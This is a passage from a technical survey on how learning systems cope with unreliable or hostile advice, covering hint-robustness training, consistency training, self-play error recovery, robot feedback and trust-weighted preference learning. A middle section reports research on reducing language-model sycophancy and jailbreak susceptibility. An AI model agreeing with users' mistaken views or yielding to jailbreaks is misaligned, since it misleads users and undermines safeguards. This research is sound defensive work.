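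L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(r⁺|z) / π₀(r⁺|z)) − log(π(r⁻|z) / π₀(r⁻|z)) ] ),

where π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the hidden score of an answer replaced by how much more probable the answer has become since training began. SCOPE applies the same pair to all four versions of the question and gives each version a quarter of the training.

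In the table, "misleading only" means ordinary DPO on the misleading version alone, and "supervised" means fine-tuning on the correct answers under all four versions. "Warning" means adding an instruction to the prompt that outside context may be unreliable, without any training.

| | No hint | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
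| Warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| Supervised | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Supervised | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
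| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE roughly halved SC2W for Qwen and cut it by about a third for Llama, without lowering accuracy in any of the other conditions. The warning, which added one sentence to the prompt, achieved nearly the same reduction, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.7 points without a hint and by 1.6 points with a correct one.

Training Llama only on misleading hints lowered its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%, far below the 70.9% it scored with no hint. A model that ignored hints would score about the same in both conditions. This one seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggests, as if every adviser were the inverted expert in the earlier wing example. Avoiding the suggested answer reduces the training loss because that answer was always wrong in the training data.

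The controls in SCOPE penalise a model for always avoiding the suggested answer, since that fails when the hint is correct, but they don't penalise it for ignoring hints altogether. The model can answer the training questions unaided, so a policy that ignores every hint would still prefer the correct answer in all four versions. To favour a model that relies on hints selectively over one that ignores them, the loss would have to include questions that the model can answer only with a good hint.

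The test results suggest that SCOPE still did not make the models indifferent to hints. A correct hint raised Llama's score by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 after. It raised the score of Qwen, which had little room to improve, by 3.6 points before training and 3.1 after. Both models thus continued to use good hints, but they did so through generalisation, as Wang and colleagues' model had to.

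Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the training data for Qwen. Replacing the matched pairs with random, unmatched ones raised SC2W from 16.3% to 23.6%, well beyond the uncertainty of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions. Leaving out the correct, irrelevant or no-hint version lowered accuracy by one to two points in most conditions and barely changed SC2W. All these comparisons rest on a single training seed, so differences of a point or two could come from the training run itself, and the evidence for the importance of matched pairs is stronger than the evidence for any one control.

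Even after SCOPE training, false answer keys overturned 30.4% of Qwen's correct answers. In a 300-example test of sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken view, Qwen followed the user's bias 18.0% of the time both before and after the training, although its overall accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.3%.

### Consistency training against sycophancy

Models learn some of their sycophancy from training on human approval, so removing it takes extra training. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier approach that trained models on synthetic questions where the user's stated opinion was uncorrelated with the right answer, which teaches a model to ignore such opinions.

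Consistency training has a similar effect and doesn't require the developer to know the right answer. The developer records the model's answer to a question, adds a biasing cue such as "I think the answer is B" to the prompt, and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. Chua and colleagues introduced this method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of cue. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same cue, and by an average of 37% with kinds of cue that were absent from training.

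In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues compared two versions of consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version matches the model's written answers with and without the cue, and the other matches its internal activations. Both versions reduced sycophancy equally well, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. Because the model supplies its own training answers, the data doesn't become outdated when developers update the model.

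Strict consistency training treats the user's opinion as irrelevant, so if the model's original answer is wrong and the user's suggestion is right, it trains the model to keep the wrong answer. Ignoring a cue does no harm when the cue carries no information, such as the order of the options, but a user's opinion is sometimes informative. A physician who questions a model's diagnosis, for example, may well have information the model lacks.

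The "supervised" rows in SCOPE's table show a method close to consistency training with a filter for correctness, since the model learns to give its own unaided correct answer whatever the hint. This method uses the same prompts and correct answers as SCOPE, but not the misled answers that SCOPE compares them with. Models trained this way resisted misleading hints about as well as those trained with SCOPE, but Llama's accuracy fell by 5.0 points with correct hints and by 2.0 points with no hint.

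### Recovering from a polluted line of reasoning

A language model that reasons at length also depends on its own earlier text, and an error there can mislead it as a bad hint would. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, train models to recover from such errors. In their method, GASP, one model plays two roles. They chose mathematics problems that the model solved four times out of four. For each one, training proceeds as follows:

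1. The model writes a correct solution, which the program cuts off at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
2. In the role of polluter, the model rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it reads naturally but misleads.
3. In the role of agent, it continues from the polluted text and gives an answer.
4. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the polluter earns 1 for a wrong one, and both roles learn by GRPO.

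As the agent improves, the polluter has to find subtler errors, so the difficulty adjusts by itself.

GRPO learns slowly at the start, when the agent almost never recovers. If all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If each attempt recovers with probability p, a group of G attempts has at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For p = 1% and G = 8, that is under 8%, so more than nine groups in ten would be wasted.

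GASP therefore adds a second training signal. It shows the model the original passage beside the polluted one and asks for a short correction, then trains it to produce that correction from the polluted passage alone. Li and colleagues also tried corrections written by GPT-5, which were less probable under the model's own distribution. They argue that a training step on improbable text yields a smaller improvement.

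They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems that each model solved reliably. GPT-5, which had no part in the self-play, planted the errors. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

| Training | Correct answers after a planted error |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% |
| Self-play without corrections | 34–44% |
| Self-play with GPT-5's corrections | 53–67% |
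| Self-play with the model's own corrections (GASP) | 96–99% |

These averages over three training runs are strong evidence of the effect. A locally plausible error made the untrained models fail most problems that they could otherwise solve every time. GASP also raised accuracy on unpolluted problems, for example from 77.2% to 82.9% for Qwen3-4B.

As with SCOPE, an agent could earn its reward by discarding the polluted passage and starting again, because it could already solve every training problem. But one result shows that the models learned more than to distrust everything, which wouldn't help them locate an error. Their success at finding the first wrong step in someone else's solution and explaining the mistake rose from 12–18% to 87–95%.

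The models were far less able to correct their own errors than planted ones. After GASP, when shown one of their own wrong answers and asked to revise it, they reached the right answer in only 6% to 11% of cases. Planted errors appear in problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors often occur in problems beyond its ability. Resisting bad advice therefore depends on having a better answer available, which GASP's main test guarantees.

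### A robot that reacts to the presence of advice

Robot policies can fail in a more basic way, by ignoring the advice altogether. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms with an unknown drift, a fixed offset that the simulator adds to every motion command. A vision-language model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, watches the robot, compares the commanded motion with the actual one, and writes feedback such as "push right, slightly".

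When Zhang and colleagues simply added this feedback to the robot policy's instructions, its success rate fell from 9% to 0% under a constant drift, from 42% to 16% under a drift drawn at random for each episode, and from 96% to 84% with no drift. They then compared the policy's planned motion with and without the feedback. The added text changed the plan in much the same way regardless of its meaning, and even feedback with the opposite meaning moved the arm in the same direction. The policy had trained only on task instructions, so a sentence about drift was unfamiliar input, like the overlong histories that disrupted DAD and RL-BOED.

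They then taught the policy to use feedback. The robot practised under drift, and the program subtracted the language model's estimate of the drift, δ̂, from each planned command a. The policy learned to output the corrected command, a − δ̂, from the camera images, the instruction and the feedback. This is a form of DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches.

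Each situation in this kind of training data comes with only one piece of feedback and one corrected command, so the policy can learn to predict the command from the situation and ignore the feedback. Counterfactual feedback prevents this. In half of the training examples, the program replaces the feedback with a description of some other drift δ̃ and changes the target to a − δ̃. In another tenth of the examples, it gives no feedback and leaves the command as planned.

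Suppose the planned sideways command is 0.30. The same camera image then has a target of 0.20 when the feedback gives a drift of +0.10, 0.40 when it gives a drift of −0.10, and 0.30 when there is no feedback, so a policy can fit all three targets only by using the feedback text.

| Version | Success, constant drift | Success, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Feedback in the prompt, no training | 0.00 | 0.16 |
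| DAgger | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| With markers that separate feedback from instruction | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| With counterfactual feedback as well | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, with eight times as many episodes | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Counterfactual feedback made the largest difference of any single step. With it, the policy also reversed its correction when given the opposite feedback. In all the trained versions in the table, only the part of the network that produces motions receives the feedback. When the part that predicts how the scene will unfold also received it, DAgger did no better than the policy without feedback.

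This training taught the robot to understand and follow feedback, but not to disregard it, because the target always matched the text, even when the text described a drift that wasn't there. Across ten language models in the watching role, the robot's success rate correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy of the model's drift estimates. With no drift, the robot succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the original policy, partly because the language model sometimes falsely reported drift and the robot acted on it.

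The language model advising the robot, rather than the robot itself, corrects errors in the advice. Its first estimates in an episode pointed only roughly in the right direction, but it looks again after every few movements. This would not protect a robot whose adviser was consistently wrong.

RoboThink and Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning are thus opposite extremes. Training favours ignoring advice if the advice is always wrong, and obeying it if it is always right. Learning to rely on advice selectively requires training data that includes both true and false advice, and in which the right action depends on both what the advice says and whether it is true. FICBO's simulated experts meet that condition, and its ablations showed how much the mixture matters.

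### Advice that is present only during training

Some methods use advice only during training, which avoids the problem at run time. Bad advice could still harm what the policy learns. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by letting a critic influence the model's attempts but not their scores.

MulFeRL trains a model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses GRPO as usual. If all eight fail, a critic, normally GPT-4o, explains what went wrong without giving the answer, and the model tries again using the critique, up to two more times. The weights change only if a program that checks final answers finds a success. When a critique turns eight failures into eight successes, the group again contains no difference for GRPO to learn from, so MulFeRL uses a separate loss that favours the new attempts over the old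 ones.

A wrong critique can waste attempts, but it can't make the program accept a wrong answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four critics to test how much the critic's quality matters. They compared MulFeRL with three other methods. SDPO trains the model to match the predictions it makes when given the critique, RLTF-FM adds the task of predicting the critique's text, and Critique-GRPO uses critiques to refine attempts. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, with no critic at test time.

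| Critic | SDPO | RLTF-FM | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| The untrained model itself | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 68.4 |

Ordinary GRPO without a critic reached 61.2. With the weakest critic, the three methods other than MulFeRL scored about three points lower even after the critic was removed, which shows lasting negative transfer. MulFeRL matched GRPO almost exactly, so the weak critic added computation but did no visible harm. This supports letting only verified successes change the weights, though the methods also differ in other ways, including how many attempts they make at a hard problem.

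A small model's critiques are often unhelpful, which isn't the same as deliberately misleading. The protection also depends on a program that can check answers, and most advice people give is about questions that have no such check.

*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide when to ask for help. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model can question up to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter expert at once. Only the final answer is rewarded, so asking raises the reward only if the replies improve that answer. *EAPO* gradually withdraws the expert by showing the model each reply with probability 1/s at training step s. Over the first 100 steps, the model gets about as much help as it would from five steps of full access.

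The trained model works without an expert at test time. Its average score on three sets of competition problems was 64.1, compared with 59.2 after the same kind of reinforcement learning without one. Training with a weaker, 14-billion-parameter expert gave an average of 61.6. When the experts were copies of the model's own starting version, the average was 58.9, slightly below training without experts, and on AIME 2024 the score fell from 67.2 to 63.7. Experts based on Llama-8B, about the same size but from a different family, gave an average of 60.7.

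Song and colleagues conclude that an expert needs strengths that the learner lacks. The result fits the earlier finding that similar models make similar errors, since a copy of the learner is likely to be wrong on the same problems and can rarely correct it. But the two kinds of small expert differ by less than two points on average, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best. None of these experts did much lasting damage, probably in part because the schedule removes nearly all contact with the expert early in training, whether the expert is good or bad.

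## Can a learner estimate how reliable each expert is?

A learner can estimate an expert's reliability if it has something to compare the expert's answers with, such as measurements, other experts' answers or the expert's earlier answers to the same question. Each of these can mislead the learner. In the simplest case, there is one expert and the learner takes the error rate as given.

### One expert with an assumed error rate

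*Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues, 2023) uses noisy expert answers to improve a GFlowNet that samples causal graphs. In an ancestral graph, an arrow from A to B means that A causes B, directly or through other variables. A double-headed arrow means that neither causes the other but a hidden common cause affects both. Coffee drinking and heart disease may be such a pair, since heavy coffee drinkers may also smoke more. Each pair of variables has four possible relations: A → B, A ← B, A ↔ B or none. Even six variables allow about 130 million valid graphs.

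No expert takes part in this stage. The network starts with an empty graph and decides on one pair of nodes at a time. A mask removes choices that would make the graph invalid, such as arrows that form a loop. The reward for a finished graph rises with its fit to the data and falls with its number of edges. The network learns to produce each graph with probability proportional to its reward.

The method then asks the expert about individual pairs, choosing the pair for which it expects to be least uncertain after the answer. Its model of the expert has one parameter, c, the probability of a correct answer. Wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three relations. If the expert has answered N times about a pair and named the relation ω in n(ω) of those answers, the updated probability of ω is

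q(ω) ∝ ρ(ω) · cⁿ⁽ω⁾ · ((1 − c)/3)^(N − n(ω)),

where ρ is the belief before any answers, which can come from the trained network.

In a made-up example, the network gives the highest probability to a hidden common cause, and c is 0.8. Each wrong answer then has a probability of about 0.067, so the expert's answer multiplies the odds of the named relation against any other by 12.

| Answers so far | A → B | A ← B | A ↔ B | None |
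|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| → | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| →, ↔ | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| →, ↔, → | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

When the network next builds a graph, it draws each pair's relation from a weighted geometric mean of its own probabilities and q. The weight can shift towards the expert as answers accumulate.

Bazaluk and colleagues prove that the probability of the true relation approaches 1 as answers accumulate, if c is above 1/4. An expert who is right 30% of the time gives each wrong answer only about 23% of the time, so the right answer eventually becomes the most common. The learner doesn't need to know c exactly, because any assumed value above 1/4 eventually leads to the same relation. But a wrong value matters a lot in the short run. A learner that assumes 0.8 when the truth is 0.3 multiplies the odds by 12 after each answer,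 when it should multiply them by only 1.3.

The proof also requires the wrong answers to be equally likely. Suppose the truth is A → B, and the expert says "→" 40% of the time and "↔" 50% of the time. The expert is right more than 1/4 of the time, but the learner still becomes certain of the wrong relation because "↔" is the most frequent answer.

Language models may well err in this way. One experiment used GPT-4o as the expert on signalling proteins in human cells and sampled ten responses per question. Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but a model can also give a wrong answer consistently. Bazaluk and colleagues also raise the possibility that a language model's training data included the answers to a public benchmark.

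The method recovered graphs more accurately than three standard methods after a few answers, both with GPT-4o and with a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time. The standard methods used the data alone, so the comparison mainly shows that expert answers help. The simulated expert also made exactly the kind of errors that the model assumes. In another version of the method, the learner estimates c from how consistent the answers are, but all the tests of graph accuracy used a fixed c.

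### An expert who doesn't fit the model

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) tests what happens when the learner's model of the expert is wrong. Its method, CaPE, keeps a large set of weighted candidate graphs. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the expert can only answer with an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other, or no edge. After each answer, CaPE multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the expert would give that answer if that candidate were the true graph.

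The model expert notices strong effects more easily than weak ones. For an edge of strength w, with the constants from the tests and ignoring a very small one, the expert reports an edge with probability

P(edge reported) ≈ u^β / (1 + u^β), where u = w/0.1.

β measures reliability. The true edges had strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, so u ranged from 5 to 15. The learner always assumed that β was 10, which makes the expert almost infallible. Bonilla and colleagues then simulated five kinds of expert who were worse than that, or at least different. The last column follows from the formula.

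| Expert | How the answers differ from the model | Errors on true edges |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | β varies between 2 and 18 from pair to pair | At most about 4% missed |
| Biased on direction | Reverses 15% of arrows | About 15% reversed |
| Abstaining | Changes 20% of arrows to "no edge" | About 20% missed |
| Very noisy | β = 1 | 6–17% missed |
| Extremely noisy | β = 0.5 | 21–31% missed |

Bonilla and colleagues report that all methods improve more slowly with the extremely noisy expert, but that CaPE "does not collapse". They don't define a threshold for collapse. Their evidence is a set of learning curves, including one for the average probability that the learner assigns to the correct answer across all pairs. CaPE remained competitive with three other ways of choosing questions, including random choice. However, the four methods differ only in which questions they ask. They share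 an update and the same wrong β, so comparing them can't reveal harm that the wrong β does to all of them.

Under the formula with β = 10, the expert should miss an edge of strength 0.5 about once in ten million times, so one mistaken "no edge" practically eliminates every candidate that contains the edge at that strength. The extremely noisy expert makes this mistake 31% of the time. Once the learner is certain about a pair, it has little reason to ask about that pair again. The damage is probably limited because each answer concerns only one pair, and the learner could ask 190 questions about the 190 pairs in the graph.

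Even the extremely noisy expert is right about most true edges. CaPE's convergence proof requires the correct answer to be more likely than either wrong one for every pair. None of the five experts seems to break this condition for edges of these strengths. Bonilla and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial experts.

### A trust weight that can be negative

With several experts, a learner can estimate each one's reliability by comparing them with one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for robots that learn from preferences. An expert sees two recordings of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), gives each expert k a trust weight α_k and assumes

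P(expert k prefers i to j) = σ( α_k · (R_i − R_j) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

R is the score from a reward model that all the experts share. With α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If recording i scores 2 points more than j, an expert prefers i 88% of the time with α = 1, 50% with α = 0, and 12% with α = −1.

Flipping works because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so an expert with weight −1 prefers i exactly as often as an expert with weight +1 prefers j. Training the reward model on a hostile expert's choice of i therefore has the same effect as training it on an honest expert's choice of j. The policy in the earlier Bayesian example also reversed an inverted expert's advice, but it could check the expert against measurements, whereas TTP has to learn the scores and the trust weights together.

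The trust weights change by gradient descent. Each comparison pushes α_k in the direction

(y − σ(α_k · ΔR)) · ΔR,

where ΔR = R_i − R_j, and y is 1 if the expert prefers i and 0 otherwise. For an expert with a weight near zero and a score gap of 2, choosing the higher-scoring recording pushes the weight up by 1, and choosing the other pushes it down by 1. An expert who chooses the higher-scoring recording in only one of ten comparisons gets a total push of 1 − 9 = −8, so the weight becomes negative. For an expert who chooses at random, the pushes cancel on average.

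Hosseini and colleagues also simulated experts who inverted only a quarter or half of their answers. TTP's trust weights for these experts ended near zero or slightly positive, so instead of inverting their answers, as it does with a consistently hostile expert, TTP mostly discounts them.

### What fixes the sign

These trust weights depend on the scores, which come from the same experts. If we multiply every score and every trust weight by −1, each product α_k · ΔR stays the same, and so does the probability of every comparison. The data therefore can't show whether three experts are honest and the fourth is hostile, or the fourth is the only honest one and all the scores are reversed. A robot that adopts the wrong explanation will try to do the opposite of what people want. Everitt and colleagues' two worlds with opposite rewards have the same symmetry.

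TTP breaks the tie by starting with the same positive trust in every expert and a reward model that scores every recording zero. The first update is therefore close to an equal vote. With three honest experts and one hostile one, the scores move towards the true ranking, and the trust weights then shift towards the honest experts. The learner comes to trust the hostile experts instead if they outnumber the honest ones three to one.

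Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial recordings whose true scores they knew, without using a robot. The table shows how often the learned scores had the right sign in 200 runs, compared with a version whose scores started at large random values.

| Experts | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
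| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

They explain the last column by noting that random scores point in an arbitrary direction before any expert votes, and that the trust weights then reinforce that direction. An arbitrary direction alone should be right about half the time, so the 18% suggests that something else contributed. Smaller random values did little harm, as the right sign still emerged in at least 92% of runs for every mixture with a reliable majority.

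The researchers also tried all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and hostile experts. Starting from zero, the learner found the right sign in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones. It did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal and chose the wrong sign when hostile experts outnumbered reliable ones. Random experts had little influence on the sign. A "reliable majority" therefore means more reliable experts than hostile ones, even if fewer than half of the group are reliable.

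Experts who share a blind spot, such as engineers who all rate wings by lift alone, can also form a harmful majority without being hostile. Even when such an engineer is in the minority, their good advice at small angles raises their trust weight while their bad advice at steep angles lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so the learner discounts the good advice along with the bad. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust weights to future work.

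### Robots with hostile experts

For the robot tests, Hosseini and colleagues added TTP to PEBBLE, an existing method that trains a reward model on comparisons and a policy on the resulting rewards. In three of the four simulated tasks, three experts were reliable and a fourth was either hostile or random. No two experts judged the same pair of recordings, so the learner couldn't count votes on a pair, and only the shared reward model linked the experts' judgements. This setting is harder than the one in the paper's proof, which assumes that experts judge some of the same pairs. The proof shows that the data then determine everything about the scores except their sign, their scale and an added constant.

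With the hostile expert, TTP succeeded in about 85% of attempts at a sweeping task, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, which gives less weight to individual comparisons that look wrong, succeeded about half as often as TTP. Success rates stayed near zero for PEBBLE by itself, which weights all comparisons equally, and for MCP, which mixes comparisons to soften the effect of errors. On a running task, TTP earned about 800 points, and the best of the other three methods earned 570.

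Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP weren't designed for an expert who is consistently wrong. The large gaps therefore mainly show the benefit of knowing which expert gave each answer. The gaps were much smaller when the fourth expert was random.

The walking task had five experts and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons. With two reliable experts and three random ones, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random expert with a hostile one raised the score to 533. The robot also scored higher with a hostile expert than with a random one in two of the other three matched mixtures, and the average advantage at 500 comparisons was 98 points. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each score is an average of only five runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

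When hostile experts dominated the mixture, additional comparisons did not help as they did elsewhere. The sign problem may explain this, since more comparisons give no evidence that the majority's ranking is reversed.

In another experiment, with two reliable, two random and one hostile expert, negative weights alone weren't enough. TTP normally gives extra emphasis to experts with large positive or negative weights, and with this emphasis the robot scored about 950. Without it, the score levelled off at about 550 because the random experts still had too much influence on the reward model. When Dawid and Skene's estimates of each expert's accuracy replaced the trust weights, the score reached about 850 and later dropped to about 700.

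### An anchor that the experts don't control

A learner can withstand a hostile majority if it has evidence that doesn't come from the experts. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used the points in a small Pac-Man game as that evidence. Eight simulated trainers occasionally called one of the agent's moves "right" or "wrong". The agent didn't know the trainers' accuracies, which were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9.

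The agent estimates the probability P that a move was the best one, using both the points and the feedback. It then estimates a trainer's accuracy on that move as

C = ( P · number of "right" + (1 − P) · number of "wrong" ) / total number of verdicts.

Because P depends on C, the agent repeats the two calculations several times and then averages C over the situations it encounters. Suppose a trainer has called a move "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. If P is 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 0.74. If P is 0.1, the same ten verdicts give 0.26. The points influence P, so they help determine whether the agent follows this trainer or does the opposite.

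All eight estimates converged to the true accuracies. The agent learned faster than both an agent without trainers and one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer that was 20% accurate was about as useful as one that was 80% accurate.

Yamagata and colleagues had signed estimates of reliability five years before TTP, but they worked with a game that had a limited number of positions and moves, and the reward was available throughout. TTP works with continuous robot movements and without access to the true reward, so it needs most of the experts to be reliable.

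A small anchor might remove that need. The sign has only two possible values, so a few comparisons from a trusted source could settle it after TTP has learned the scores. If each trusted comparison independently gives the right sign with probability 0.8, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors as future work but don't test them.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

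Instead of comparing several experts who do the same job, a learner can compare different kinds of feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine four kinds to learn one reward function R:

p(R | feedback) ∝ p(R) · p(preferences | R) · p(demonstrations | R) · p(ratings | R) · p(stops | R).

Each factor is a model of how people give that kind of feedback. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the total future reward after that action if every later action is the best available. A rating is one of five grades, separated by thresholds on the reward. A supervisor becomes more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate. Calculating p(R | feedback) exactly takes too much computation, so a neural network learns an approximation.

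MAVRL doesn't estimate how reliable each source is in these tests. A source's influence depends on how much feedback it provides and how much noise is assumed in the model. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the sources are corrupted but the assumptions stay the same. They made preferences and demonstrations almost random, added noise to the ratings, and simulated a supervisor who was much slower to stop the agent than assumed.

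The table shows results for two small grid worlds, averaged over ten runs. A score of 100 corresponds to a nearly optimal policy and 0 to random actions. "Alone" means the learner had only the corrupted source, and "combined" means it also had the other three.

| Corrupted source | Cliff world: alone | Cliff world: combined | Sparse world: alone | Sparse world: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 46.9 | 90.3 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
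| Demonstrations | 15.0 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 50.0 |
| Ratings | 29.6 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 29.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| All four | – | 43.2 | – | 50.0 |

Without corruption, the combined learner scored 100 in both worlds. The other sources almost fully made up for corrupted preferences, ratings or stops, but they couldn't offset corrupted demonstrations. Corrupting the demonstrations alone was about as harmful as corrupting everything. The averages have standard errors of up to 17 points, but the drop to 38.1 and 50.0 is too large to be due to chance.

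The size of the drop is surprising because these worlds had only one demonstration, along with 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 observations of whether and when the supervisor stopped the agent. A likely reason is that the model greatly overestimated the demonstrator's reliability, using β = 10 when the actual value was 0.1. If one action is worth 0.5 less than another, the actual demonstrator chooses the two almost equally often, but the model predicts that the better one will be chosen about 148 times as often. The learner therefore treats each nearly random step as strong evidence that the chosen action was good, and a demonstration has many steps. A source that supplies very little data can thus dominate the others when the learner overestimates its reliability.

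In molecule design, the two sources might be laboratory measurements and chemists' judgements. One way to combine them is a gate, a network that decides separately for each molecule how much weight each source gets:

r(x) = g(x) · r_lab(x) + (1 − g(x)) · r_chem(x).

Here r_lab is a model fitted to measurements, r_chem is a model fitted to chemists' judgements, and g(x) is between 0 and 1. Unlike TTP's trust weights, g can vary across the design space, so the chemists' judgements can count for more on the kinds of molecules they know well.

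If the gate learns g using further laboratory measurements as training targets, it can learn where the chemists are wrong and reduce their weight there. But suppose the laboratory test gives false positives for one class of molecules, and the chemists recognise them as false. The new measurements contain the same error, so they agree with r_lab and contradict the chemists. The gate then learns to ignore the chemists on the molecules where their judgement is most needed.

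## Can a method guarantee that a bad expert does no lasting harm?

A learner that misjudges its experts can end up worse off than one with no experts. Some methods avoid this risk by limiting how much any expert can influence the search, without judging the expert at all. This limit makes it possible to prove that, under stated conditions, even a bad expert leaves the method no worse in the long run than having no expert (a no-harm guarantee). But 30 tests are too few for a long-run guarantee to be enough, so an engineer with that budget also needs to know how much harm the expert can do before it runs out.

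### An influence that fades on a schedule

πBO, which competed with FICBO in the wing task, takes the acquisition function a(x) of ordinary Bayesian optimisation and multiplies it by the expert's score u(x) raised to a shrinking power:

a(x) · u(x)^(β/(t + 1)).

Here t is the number of tests already completed, and the user chooses β to express confidence in the expert. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) introduced the original version, *πBO*, in which u(x) is the user's probability that x is the best candidate. They let its influence fade because the surrogate improves with every measurement while the user's scores stay the same. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an earlier study that supports this reasoning, in which expert knowledge sped up the initial exploration but a purely algorithmic search was more efficient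 later.

Suppose β is 2 and the expert gives a bad wing 10 or 1,000 times the score of a good one. The table shows how many times higher the good wing's acquisition value must be for πBO to choose it.

| Tests completed (t) | Tenfold preference | Thousandfold preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 29 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 99 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

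By the 30th test, the tenfold error hardly matters, but the expert has in effect already chosen the first few wings. With the thousandfold error, the expert strongly influences more than half the budget.

Hvarfner and colleagues prove a guarantee for πBO with expected improvement. Its worst-case loss after n tests is at most

(highest score / lowest score)^(β/n)

times the worst-case loss of expected improvement without an expert. The loss is the gap between the best candidate found and the true optimum. The proof assumes that the surrogate's settings stay fixed, that the objective is about as smooth as the surrogate expects, and that every candidate has a score above zero. As n grows, the factor approaches 1, so even a terrible expert does no harm in the limit.

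This implies little about a search with 30 tests. The factor depends on the highest and lowest scores in the design space, and a narrow bell curve can easily make one score a million times another. With β = 2, the factor is then still 2.5 after 30 tests. The bound it multiplies also shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/3) in three dimensions, so halving it takes eight times as many tests. Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance depends on the user's choice of scores and β.

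They set β to a tenth of the planned number of tests, so the exponent falls more slowly in a longer search and is always 0.1 at the last test. For 30 tests, β is 3, and a tenfold preference counts as 1,000-fold at the first test, twofold at the tenth and 1.3-fold at the last.

They also tested πBO with a "wrong" prior, a narrow distribution in the worst region of the space. On three problems with two, six and eight inputs, πBO recovered to about the same regret as ordinary Bayesian optimisation within 100 tests. The ordinary optimiser also started by testing the prior's most probable point, so the comparison slightly understates the harm. With good priors, regret was up to ten times lower. On one image-classification task, πBO did better after 4 tests than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50.

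### Treating the expert as less and less certain

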